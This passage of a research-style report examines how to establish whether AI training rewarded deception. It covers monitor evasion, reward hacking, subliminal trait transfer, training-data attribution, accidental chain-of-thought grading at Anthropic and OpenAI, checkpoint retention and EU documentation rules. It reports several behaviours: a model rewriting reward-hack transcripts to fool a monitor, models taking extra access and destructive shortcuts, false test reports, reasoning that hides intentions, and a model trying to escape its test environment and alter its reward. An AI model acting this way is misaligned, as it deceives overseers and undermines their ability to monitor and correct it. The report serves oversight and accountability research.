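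A monitor can miss even the detectable kinds. Anthropic's training monitor reliably flagged every dataset it was given from earlier research on emergent misalignment. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks to make them harder to spot. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks rated below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

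The division matters to a dispute about why Mythos Preview misbehaved. After trial use inside the company, Anthropic added training environments to discourage the model from giving itself extra access, taking destructive shortcuts and going beyond its assigned task. Similar behaviour had sometimes succeeded as reward hacking, so Anthropic accepts that direct misalignment may have contributed. But it considers the known misbehaviour mainly accidental misgeneralisation, which it would not expect to see directly in the training data. It also blames a lack of training tasks covering such situations, and possibly errors in how it built its environments.

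That judgment may well be right, but it is hard to test from the records alone, because misgeneralisation would leave no direct evidence in them. A developer accused of rewarding deception could offer the same explanation for any behaviour that the records don't show being rewarded. An adjudicator should ask for positive evidence, such as a repeat of the training without the episodes in which similar behaviour was rewarded. If the misbehaviour persisted, the developer's explanation would be much stronger.

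### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

Emergent misalignment matters here because reward hacking is common in training. In a 2025 study, Anthropic deliberately used reward hacking to make models from the Claude Sonnet 4 generation misaligned. Anthropic has not found that small changes to its normal training readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, but it has limited confidence that this result holds for Mythos Preview, which is much more capable.

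*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern across separate training runs. In runs where the model learned to reward hack, misalignment scores rose clearly around the time the hacking began. Scores did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. This is a correlation, but the timing makes a causal link more plausible.

The same study tested inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable. Models trained this way still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. Training a model on documents that described hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not give the same protection, although the model came to endorse that view when questioned. Two developers could therefore reward identical hacks but produce very different models because they used different prompts. Auditors could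 not see this difference in an episode log that kept the model's output and score but not the prompt.

### Habits inherited from other models

A model can also learn a habit from another model's outputs. The scores that originally favoured the habit are then in the records of a different training run, which may belong to a different company.

The habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI traced to its "Nerdy" reward signal, is a harmless example. OpenAI says rewarded outputs can then become example answers in later training, which strengthens the habit. GPT-5.5 was released without the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become a habit. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of creature words in GPT-5.5's example answers from the effect of any rewards in GPT-5.5's own training.

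Suppose the hypothetical coding assistant's false test reports had fooled its raters, and the developer then trained a new assistant on those reports as example answers. The new assistant would also report falsely, although no rater had scored its outputs. On an etiological account, the copied reports could keep the function they had acquired in the first assistant, much as a firefly's flash keeps the function it had in the firefly's ancestors. An adjudicator who accepted this reasoning would need the first assistant's rater labels and proof that its outputs were in the new assistant's training data.

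Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Anthropic models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest had incentives to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. If a recent model leaves something out of its reasoning, the scores that led to the omission could have been given to a model several generations earlier.

Reading the inherited data may not reveal which traits it can pass to a model. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and researchers remove anything that is not a number. A "student" model trained on the sequences then starts naming cats as its favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found a similar effect with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose by up to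 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of that animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

This route may be rare in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test, a student's references to wolves rose from 9% to 50% with the same instructions as in training, but only to 13% without instructions.

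An inherited habit is more likely to come from ordinary imitation, as with the goblins, than from subliminal transfer. In either case, the provenance record should list the name and version of the model that produced each batch of data, the full prompt it received and any filtering afterwards. For subliminal traits, this record may be the only evidence, since Gisler and colleagues conclude that inspecting the content cannot detect the transfer.

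### Tracing an output to its training data

An investigator with all the data still has to find the examples that matter. Training-data attribution estimates which examples made a model more likely to produce a given output. The best-known methods use influence functions, which estimate how the model would have changed if the developer had left out one example. In a common form, the influence of a training example z on an output z′ is

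I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability. ∇L is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. H, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. The influence is large when learning z moves the weights in a direction that also makes z′ more probable.

The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the loss, but developers usually stop well before that. For a language model, H is also far too large to compute with directly, so every practical method approximates it.

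In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested methods that rank training sentences by their influence on a model. They trained one model on all the text and another without every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the cases where only the first model had learned it. They checked how many of the ten top-ranked sentences contained that pattern or fact. The best method reached 86% for one simple pattern but only 30% for words like "himself", where an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. For facts it reached 35% on one body of text and 26% on Wikipedia. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related in some way, for example by mentioning Paris without France.

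Those models were small. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on larger models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. They warn that attribution errors could lead to "unwarranted blame".

The choice of method can also change which training examples appear to matter. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that no method was best on every task. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on models with up to 8 billion weights. Methods based on different kinds of information, such as shared words and the model's internal activity, agreed little about which examples mattered. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supported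 their claim. An adjudicator could reduce this risk by choosing the method before either side sees the results.

Data attribution is weakest in training with rewards, where a finding about selection history most depends on it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that each episode changes the model and so changes the episodes that follow. Leaving one out would alter the rest of the run. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a model with 1.5 billion weights and tried to find the episodes that had taught it. A control that ignored the behaviour and ranked training steps only by how strongly they pushed on the weights did more than four times better than chance. It matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. Results for individual episodes changed from run to run.

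The most convincing use of attribution so far combines it with retraining. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2, an openly documented model with 7 billion weights. The model refused harmful requests but complied about 7% of the time if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. This behaviour appeared after training on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Twenty other models had written the answers, and GPT-4o had graded them. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

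Xiao and Aranguri measured how OLMo's internal activity differed between refusing and complying. They then ranked the training pairs, each made up of a preferred and a rejected answer, by how closely the difference between the two answers matched that measurement. Retraining without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78%. The ranking cost about $30 in computing, a tenth as much as a gradient-based method. They chose OLMo because testing the result required the post-training data, the training software and the intermediate checkpoints, which few developers release.

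Retraining can be a heavy burden even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes training 270 models with different groups of data removed to check one set of attributions. Each model had only 67 million weights, and the researchers lacked the resources to run the same check on a larger scale. An adjudicator would more likely order one or two retraining runs to test the examples that attribution had ranked highest.

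An investigator can use attribution to choose which of several hundred thousand examples to read and have experts score again. Attribution cannot show whether those examples scored well because they misled the raters, so the adjudicator would still need the raters' reasons or a second rating.

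## Checkpoints and grader logs: the accidental grading of reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI

Attribution can lead an investigator to suspicious training examples, but only saved checkpoints and repeated runs can show whether those examples changed the model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each found that graders had read a model's chain of thought during part of its training. The models had already been released, and both companies tried to determine whether the resulting scores had changed what the model wrote in its chain of thought. These investigations are the closest anyone has come to examining whether training selected a commercial model for deception.

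### Why grading the reasoning can reward misleading reasoning

Developers read a model's reasoning to learn how it reached an answer and whether it intended to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this monitoring but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that development decisions could weaken it.

One such decision is whether to show the grader the reasoning. Training adjusts the weights for the reasoning and the answer together, so it always shapes the reasoning to some extent. But the wording of the reasoning can raise or lower the score only if the grader sees it. Otherwise, two attempts with the same answer get the same score, whatever their reasoning contains.

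Suppose the hypothetical coding assistant attempts a task three times without running any tests. In one attempt, it reports that it ran no tests. It ends the other two with "all tests pass", but in only one of them does it admit in its reasoning that the report is false.

| Attempt | Score if the grader sees only the code and message | Score if it also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 3 | 3 |
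| False report, admitted in the reasoning | 8 | 2 |
| False report, not admitted in the reasoning | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 6.3 | 4.3 |

When the grader cannot see the reasoning, both false reports score 1.7 points above average, so training strengthens them equally. When the grader can see it, the report whose reasoning includes the admission scores 2.3 points below average and the other scores 3.7 above, so training favours false reports whose reasoning leaves out the truth. That reasoning scored higher because it misled the grader, which would satisfy the first two elements of a selection-history finding.

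Showing a grader the reasoning can also lead training to discourage false reports. If the assistant had made only the honest attempt and the one with the admission, the honest attempt would have scored higher. The effect depends on which kinds of attempt the model makes and how the grader scores them.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes experiments on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case through training against a monitor. Further training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's output made it more useful in all three. An adjudicator would therefore also have to examine the training done after graders saw the reasoning, because it might have undone the damage.

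### What Anthropic disclosed

In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reported that the technical error had exposed the reasoning to scoring code in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, a type of reward model. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

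*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error that exposed the reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders had earlier seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether staff should prevent it. The post speculates that many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that one person could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that creating a process to catch most faulty environments would have taken a couple of weeks.

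The figures changed in August, when Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes the report's estimates of the share of training episodes whose reasoning had leaked into the reward calculation.

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
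| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Mythos Preview's figure may be lower than in April because the new estimate counts only episodes that Anthropic trained on. Thezvi describes all the figures as lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were closed.

Outsiders can easily misread a brief disclosure. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, took the April figure of 8% to apply to all three affected models, but for Opus 4.6 that was 40 times the later estimate.

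Webull, a brokerage site that carries financial news, reports that Anthropic aims to bring the share of affected episodes below 0.1% with new controls. That would be a large improvement, but the share does not measure the effect on the model. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 would have met the target, yet it could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour because it occurred so late in training.

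### Anthropic's evidence about the effect

Two results in the April update bear on whether Mythos Preview's reasoning had changed. In one, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. This suggests that the reasoning did not contain hidden meanings that a paraphrase would destroy. The test cannot show whether the model had left something out of its reasoning.

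The other result came from SHADE-Arena, an evaluation that gives a model a secret side task. In attempts with long reasoning, earlier models completed the side task undetected about 0% of the time, compared with about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. According to thezvi, Anthropic concluded in August that exposing the reasoning to graders had made it substantially less useful to monitors, though the company saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

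A comparison between different models is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be correct. Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors and differed from them in many ways. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies several other possible causes. Training with rewards or on data written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture help a model solve problems without writing out its reasoning. An adjudicator would have to rule out these causes before blaming the graders.

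### OpenAI's scan of past training runs

The post about Anthropic's errors praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of scoring, since those models often described their intention to misbehave. OpenAI later found that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system to detect when graders could see the reasoning, and a scan of past training runs found several cases.

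OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its account before publication. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The affected grader model had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes, which OpenAI argued was unlikely to have had a substantial effect.

OpenAI's first piece of evidence was a comparison of scores from a grader that saw the reasoning and one that did not. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. This bears on the second element of a selection-history finding, whether misleading reasoning earned higher scores. If the grader ignored the reasoning, misleading reasoning could not have raised the score.

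OpenAI also measured monitorability, meaning how well an observer can identify aspects of the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Finally, OpenAI tested how much a model's reasoning has to be graded before it changes. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had in training, and those amounts did not change the properties tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

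Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removed 80% of the concern that learning about the error would otherwise have added.

### How a small effect could remain

The comparison of graders could miss a small difference. The reviewer suggests that two graders that don't see the reasoning might disagree on 3% of episodes merely because their prompts differ. A further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would then be hard to notice, but it could still matter because the training run was so large.

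The monitorability score could also miss a change, because it covers only some of the things a model might reveal. The reviewer imagines that in 0.1% of the affected episodes, the model's reasoning mentions an unintended goal of gaining power. The grader gives those episodes lower scores and scores the rest normally. Over time the model stops mentioning the goal, but the rest of its reasoning is unchanged, so the monitorability score stays the same.

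If the whole run had 10 million episodes (an invented number), the affected grader would have scored 150,000 of them, and 150 of those would have mentioned the goal. That is 1.5 in 100,000 episodes overall. Redwood Research multiplies the same percentages but prints 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The printed figure fits a different case in the review's footnotes, in which the reasoning changes the grader's verdict in 1% of affected episodes.

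The mistake matters because the reviewer then uses the larger figure. The reviewer guesses that the run might have contained ten trillion tokens. At 1.5 in 10,000, grading of the reasoning would have affected 1.5 billion of them, which is plausibly more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such grading damages monitorability. At the correct rate for the imagined case, it would have affected 150 million, so that comparison may no longer hold.

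The correction makes the imagined case less worrying but doesn't rule it out. In the other 98.5% of episodes, the graders could not see the reasoning, so their scores gave the model no direct incentive to keep mentioning the goal. The effect of even a weak incentive to stop mentioning it might therefore build up.

How far the effect of grading the reasoning would build up depends on how training responds to small differences in score. Each attempt affects the weight update in proportion to its score minus the average. If a score is the sum of a part based on the answer and a small part based on the reasoning, the update is also the sum of two parts. Making the reasoning's part 10,000 times smaller makes its effect on each update 10,000 times weaker, but 10,000 times as many episodes would produce the same total effect. The reviewer relies on this rule of thumb, which holds for simple training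 algorithms that take small steps, but notes that the leading developers probably know much more about whether it holds in practice.

OpenAI's experiments reduce the doubt but do not eliminate it, because training might change some properties of reasoning faster than others. Every episode shows how confident the reasoning sounds, but an unintended goal might appear in only one in a thousand. The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that training suppressed mentions of such goals, or of something similarly worrying, and suggests repeating the experiments with rare admissions of this kind.

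### Three ways to treat undisclosed facts

Redwood Research could not settle the question, partly because OpenAI withheld the amount of computing it used for training with rewards, which it considers commercially sensitive. The reviewer calls this the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many episodes the 1.5% represents. OpenAI staff also said that the imagined case was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Those reasons may well have been good, since staff or automated monitors would probably have noticed a model mentioning alarming goals in one episode in a thousand.

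The reviewer considers three ways to deal with such gaps.

- **Assume the best.** If the undisclosed facts support OpenAI, its conclusion looks very reasonable.
- **Ignore undefended claims.** If an assertion counts for nothing without evidence, the case looks somewhat weaker. The reviewer mostly took this approach.
- **Assume the worst.** If OpenAI chose what to publish in order to persuade readers, the evidence is not convincing at all.

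An adjudicator would have to choose between these approaches before weighing the evidence, because the same post could clear OpenAI under one approach but not another. Ignoring undefended claims seems the fairest starting point when a developer has a legitimate reason for secrecy. The developer could then strengthen its case by showing the adjudicator the missing figures in confidence.

Outside review of Anthropic's report was also limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluator METR using only the company's internal version of the report.

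### Rescoring episodes with different reasoning

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* proposes testing whether a grader reacts to the reasoning by changing only the reasoning in random episodes and checking whether the score changes. Scores from a language model vary slightly between attempts, so an investigator would also have to score the unchanged episodes more than once and look for differences larger than that variation.

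For the coding assistant, the investigator could take an attempt in which the model falsely reports that tests passed and admits this in its reasoning. The investigator would then make two copies, one without the admission and one with the admission reworded but its meaning unchanged. The code, commands and closing message would be identical in all three versions. If only the copy without the admission scored higher, the grader had been penalising honesty in the reasoning. If both copies scored higher, the grader might have been penalising the original wording. The copies should be about as long as the original, in case the reward includes a penalty for length.

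A developer could run a simpler version before training, in which any effect of the reasoning on the score is a fault. An investigator who wants to know how much a fault mattered would need many more episodes. Using the reviewer's guess that two graders without the reasoning disagree 3% of the time, about 6,000 episodes would be enough to detect a further 1% of disagreement. Detecting a further 0.1% would take about half a million. (Both figures require the difference to be three times the typical chance variation.)

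Random sampling is inefficient when the suspected effect occurs only in rare episodes. If 0.1% of episodes contained admissions, a sample of 6,000 would include only about six. An investigator could instead search the stored reasoning for admissions and rescore only those episodes. A few dozen might be enough to show that the grader consistently penalised admissions. The search should concentrate on the beginning of the affected stage, because the model may have stopped making admissions by the end. A drop from 150 admissions in the first 100,000 episodes to five in the last 100,000 would itself be evidence.

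This test requires the same grader records as any other rescoring, along with two more that a developer might not think to keep.

| Record | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|
| The full reasoning, stored separately from the answer | The investigator can change one without changing the other |

| The checkpoint that produced each episode | The investigator can follow admissions over the course of training |

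Saving only a summary of the reasoning would not be enough, because the summary might leave out the sentence that lowered the score. Storage should not be a serious obstacle. The reviewer guesses that OpenAI's run was ten trillion tokens long, which is roughly 40 terabytes of uncompressed text.

### Before-and-after checkpoints and reruns

Rescoring can show that a grader rewarded misleading reasoning, but an investigator needs checkpoints from before and after the affected training stage to show that the model learned from it.

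Suppose a developer collects from each checkpoint 1,000 attempts in which the model took a forbidden shortcut. The earlier checkpoint mentions the shortcut in its reasoning in 600 attempts, and the later one in 450. As with the coding assistant's false test reports, the developer then repeats the training stage without the suspected cause, in this case by hiding the reasoning from the grader. If the resulting model mentions the shortcut in 590 of 1,000 such attempts, exposure to the grader explains nearly all of the drop. If it mentions the shortcut in 470, other parts of training explain most of the drop, and the difference of 20 from the later checkpoint is within chance variation for samples of this size.

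Two runs with the same settings can also produce somewhat different models, because exact repetition is hard on large computing systems. Several reruns would show how much of the difference is due to chance, but each adds to the cost. OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant is good evidence about that model but weaker evidence about GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose reasoning may have changed differently under the same pressure.

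Where a full rerun would cost too much, an investigator could compare tasks that the error affected with tasks that it didn't. Anthropic's April error affected office work but not software engineering. A reader of the post about Anthropic's errors asked in a comment whether the model's control over its reasoning differs between the affected and unaffected areas. If the reasoning became less informative to the same extent in both, the graders would be a less likely cause. The test would be inconclusive if habits the model learned in office work had spread to software engineering.

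Anthropic used checkpoints more directly after another training mistake. According to the August report, as quoted by thezvi, the company had built a set of examples in which the model misbehaved and then admitted it. The model was supposed to learn only the admission, but a bug also trained it to misbehave. Anthropic compared the new model with a Mythos Preview checkpoint from a similar point in training and found it about twice as likely to continue harmful text that someone had already placed in its reply. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but the company still restarted training from a point before the faulty examples. The new run produced Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

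That comparison was useful because Anthropic could still measure an earlier model partway through its training. The comparison alone could not prove that the bug was responsible, since the two models differed in other ways. The improvement after the fix is stronger evidence that it was.

Restarts also affect whether rewarded behaviour shaped the released model. ITmedia's Japanese news report *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* describes how Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. The scores from those days could not have directly shaped the released weights, even if they rewarded deceptive outputs. An investigator who had the logs but no record of the restart might blame the model's behaviour on training that Anthropic had discarded. The outputs from those days could still have influenced the model if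 Anthropic had reused them as training data.

ITmedia also reports that Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment and alter its own reward function. The model did not behave comparably before this training, so the training appears to have caused the change. Anthropic's released models did not behave comparably either. The experiment shows what a large amount of rewarded hacking can do to a model, but an adjudicator could not use it to conclude that a particular released model had changed in the same way.

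### Which checkpoints to keep

A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. The weights are enough to run the checkpoint and test its behaviour. Resuming training as before also requires the optimiser state, which the training software uses to decide how far to move each weight. Common software keeps two running averages for each weight and a more precise copy of the weight itself. At four bytes each, these add 12 terabytes, for a total of 14.

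Saving a checkpoint every hour for 60 days would take about 20,000 terabytes of storage and cost roughly $400,000 a month, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte. But an adjudicator would not need most of these checkpoints, so a developer could keep a much smaller set.

| Checkpoints | Number | Optimiser state | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start of post-training and the end of each of four stages, including the released model | 5 | Yes | 70 TB |
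| Evenly spaced points in the run | 20 | No | 40 TB |
| Additional points in the last tenth of the run | 10 | No | 20 TB |
| The start and end of one discarded period of training | 2 | No | 4 TB |

This comes to 134 terabytes, or about $2,700 a month at the same price. The five complete checkpoints would allow reruns of whole stages, and the others would help date a change in behaviour. The extra copies near the end would help with faults like the smaller error in Opus 4.6. A developer should also save a complete checkpoint before any major change to its graders or reward mix, since it might need to repeat the training without that change.

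Even spacing of checkpoints matters because nobody knows in advance which part of a run will be disputed. OpenAI discovered its grading error by scanning old runs, and Anthropic was still revising its figures for Mythos Preview four months after first disclosing them. A developer that deleted its intermediate checkpoints when it released a model could find such an error in its logs but have no way to measure its effect.

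## Documentation duties in European and American AI law

No AI law in the European Union, California or New York prohibits a developer from deleting a model's intermediate checkpoints on the day it releases the model. The laws there require documents about training, some of which developers must keep for ten years, but almost all of these are descriptions that the developer writes itself. A finding that a model was selected for deceiving its evaluators would depend on the underlying records: raters' labels and reasons, reward-model versions, environment and grader code, checkpoints, and data provenance.

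### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products. The duties of providers, the companies that put these models on the market, began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the providers.

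Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets out the central duty. Providers must write technical documentation that covers the model's "training and testing process" and its evaluation results, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request (European Commission, *Article 53*, official text with amendments up to July 2026). They must also publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models with public weights are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

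Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and where the data came from. The item on optimisation comes closest to covering selection history, but it concerns what the developer intended. The developer of the hypothetical coding assistant could truthfully write that it designed the assistant to give helpful and accurate reports, as judged by raters. However, those raters rewarded false test reports because they could not see the command logs.

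The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the list into a Model Documentation Form. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The form suggests 400 words on the training process, 200 on why the developer made its main choices, and 300 on how it obtained and selected the data, including how people annotated it. With the other written questions about data, the suggested total is about 2,000 words. The form records provenance separately, with tick boxes for sources such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data.

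A sample answer in the form indicates how much detail the Commission expects. It describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", meaning ten passes through the data. It leaves out who gave the preferences, what they could see when they chose, and whether the developer trained a reward model on their choices.

In its hidden-objective experiment, Anthropic trained a model on half a million invented documents about reward-model errors. The company could probably have satisfied the form by ticking the box for "synthetic data" and adding a sentence about the Claude model that wrote the documents. An investigator reading the form would have learned that synthetic data was used, but not that it described the errors the model went on to exploit.

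The Code is more helpful on changes over time. Signatories must update their documentation when something relevant changes, including for new versions of the same model, and keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. These rules came too late for the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's two public accounts of that update left it unclear when the company began training on users' clicks. A dated series of forms might have settled that, because a new reward signal is plausibly a relevant change, though the forms would not have had to give the signal's weight.

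Providers must also name on the form any general-purpose model already on the market that they modified to make the new one. They must give evidence of the model's authenticity "where available", such as a hash if they distribute the model's files or a web address if they run it as a service. A web address does not identify the weights behind it. Most leading models are available only as services, and for these the form gives an adjudicator no way to confirm that weights handed over years later are the ones customers used.

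### Extra duties for the most advanced models

Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Code's chapter on this, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines deception by its effects, as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". These include noticing an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. Signatories therefore have to consider whether a model deceives, but they can do so without examining whether training rewarded the deception.

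The chapter requires detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its place in larger AI systems, the evaluations and the safety measures. Signatories keep these descriptions for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They also keep track of key decisions in assessing and reducing systemic risk. This could matter to an adjudicator if, for example, staff discovered that a grader was accepting invented answers and chose to continue training. The company might need to be able to document that decision, provided it had treated the problem as part of a systemic risk.

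Before a model's release, the AI Office receives a Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require. The report needs only a "high-level description" of the training method and data. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five samples are enough to show what an evaluation looked like, but too few to measure how often a model behaves in a certain way. In the coding assistant example, the checkpoint from before the disputed stage falsely reported success on 4% of tasks that could not be tested, and the later checkpoint did so on 31%. Five random samples would include at least one false report 18% of the time for the earlier checkpoint and 84% of the time for the later one. One false report among the five would therefore be compatible with either rate. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but the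 samples all come from tests of the model, so they don't show which outputs earned a high score in training.

The Model Report must also cover material changes in risk, and one of the chapter's examples is a chain of thought becoming harder for people to read. This seems similar to Anthropic's conclusion that exposing Mythos Preview's reasoning to graders had made that reasoning less useful to monitors. A signatory that reached such a conclusion might have to inform the AI Office, but it could still delete the grader logs that supported the conclusion.

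After a serious incident, signatories must analyse the root cause, including the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs. They keep the documentation for at least five years. A thorough analysis could trace a deceptive output back to training. But the reporting duty applies only to severe outcomes, such as a death, serious harm to property or a serious cybersecurity breach, and not to lesser harms such as a customer losing a week to untested code.

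### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and for those that serve as safety components of certain products. The Act's *Annex IV* requires their technical documentation to cover the provenance of the training data, how the provider obtained and selected it, the labelling procedures, and changes to the system over its lifetime. Article 18 requires providers to keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

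Annex IV also requires "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons", which are the closest the Act comes to requiring original records. However, the duty covers only testing and validation, not the episodes in which the model earned its rewards. The item on labelling is similarly limited. A provider could describe the instructions it gave to raters, which would help an adjudicator interpret their scores, and still discard every score.

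These rules do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards, which could require more detailed records than the annex does.

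The high-risk rules may not cover the company that has the evidence. If a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on another company's model, the firm has to document how it used the model, but it probably has none of the records from the model's post-training.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation for a general-purpose model and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

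The AI Office could use these powers to ask for rater labels or a reward model. It would have to connect the request to the Act's existing duties, and rewarding deception does not in itself breach them. It might argue that it needed the labels to check whether the provider had properly assessed its model's tendency to deceive.

The bigger obstacle is that a provider can hand over only the records it still has. If it deleted the labels a year before the request, when no rule required it to keep them, it can truthfully reply that they no longer exist. The EU's new product-liability rules have the same limit, since a court can order a defendant to disclose only the evidence at its disposal.

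The Commission could narrow the gap without a new law. Article 53 empowers it to amend Annex XI as technology develops, so it could add a dated list of reward-model versions or hashes of the main checkpoints. It is less clear that the Commission could require providers to keep the labels themselves, because the article covers documentation and a million individual scores may not count as documentation.

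### Complying while deleting the records

Suppose the coding assistant's developer signs the Code, completes the form accurately, and then deletes everything from training except the final weights.

| Subject in the form | An accurate answer | What nobody could establish afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Reinforcement learning on bug-fixing tasks, with a reward model trained on human ratings | Which version of the reward model scored the false reports, and how highly |
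| What the model optimises for | Working code and clear reports, as judged by raters | Whether the scores depended on the false impression |
| How people annotated the data | Trained contractors rated the code and closing message out of 10 | Which attempts received 8 points, and the raters' reasons |
| Data provenance | Ticks for private datasets and synthetic data | Whether another model's example answers taught the habit |
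| Models it derives from | Not applicable | How often earlier checkpoints reported falsely |

None of these answers is false or evasive. The developer would have to protect the completed form from accidental changes and keep it for ten years. An adjudicator in 2036 could use it to establish that human ratings shaped the assistant, but not that those ratings rewarded a falsehood.

A more forthcoming developer might add that the raters could not see the command logs, which would be valuable evidence of how they could have been fooled. But the form has no question about what raters could see, and a developer that had not noticed the problem would have no reason to mention it.

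### California's two laws

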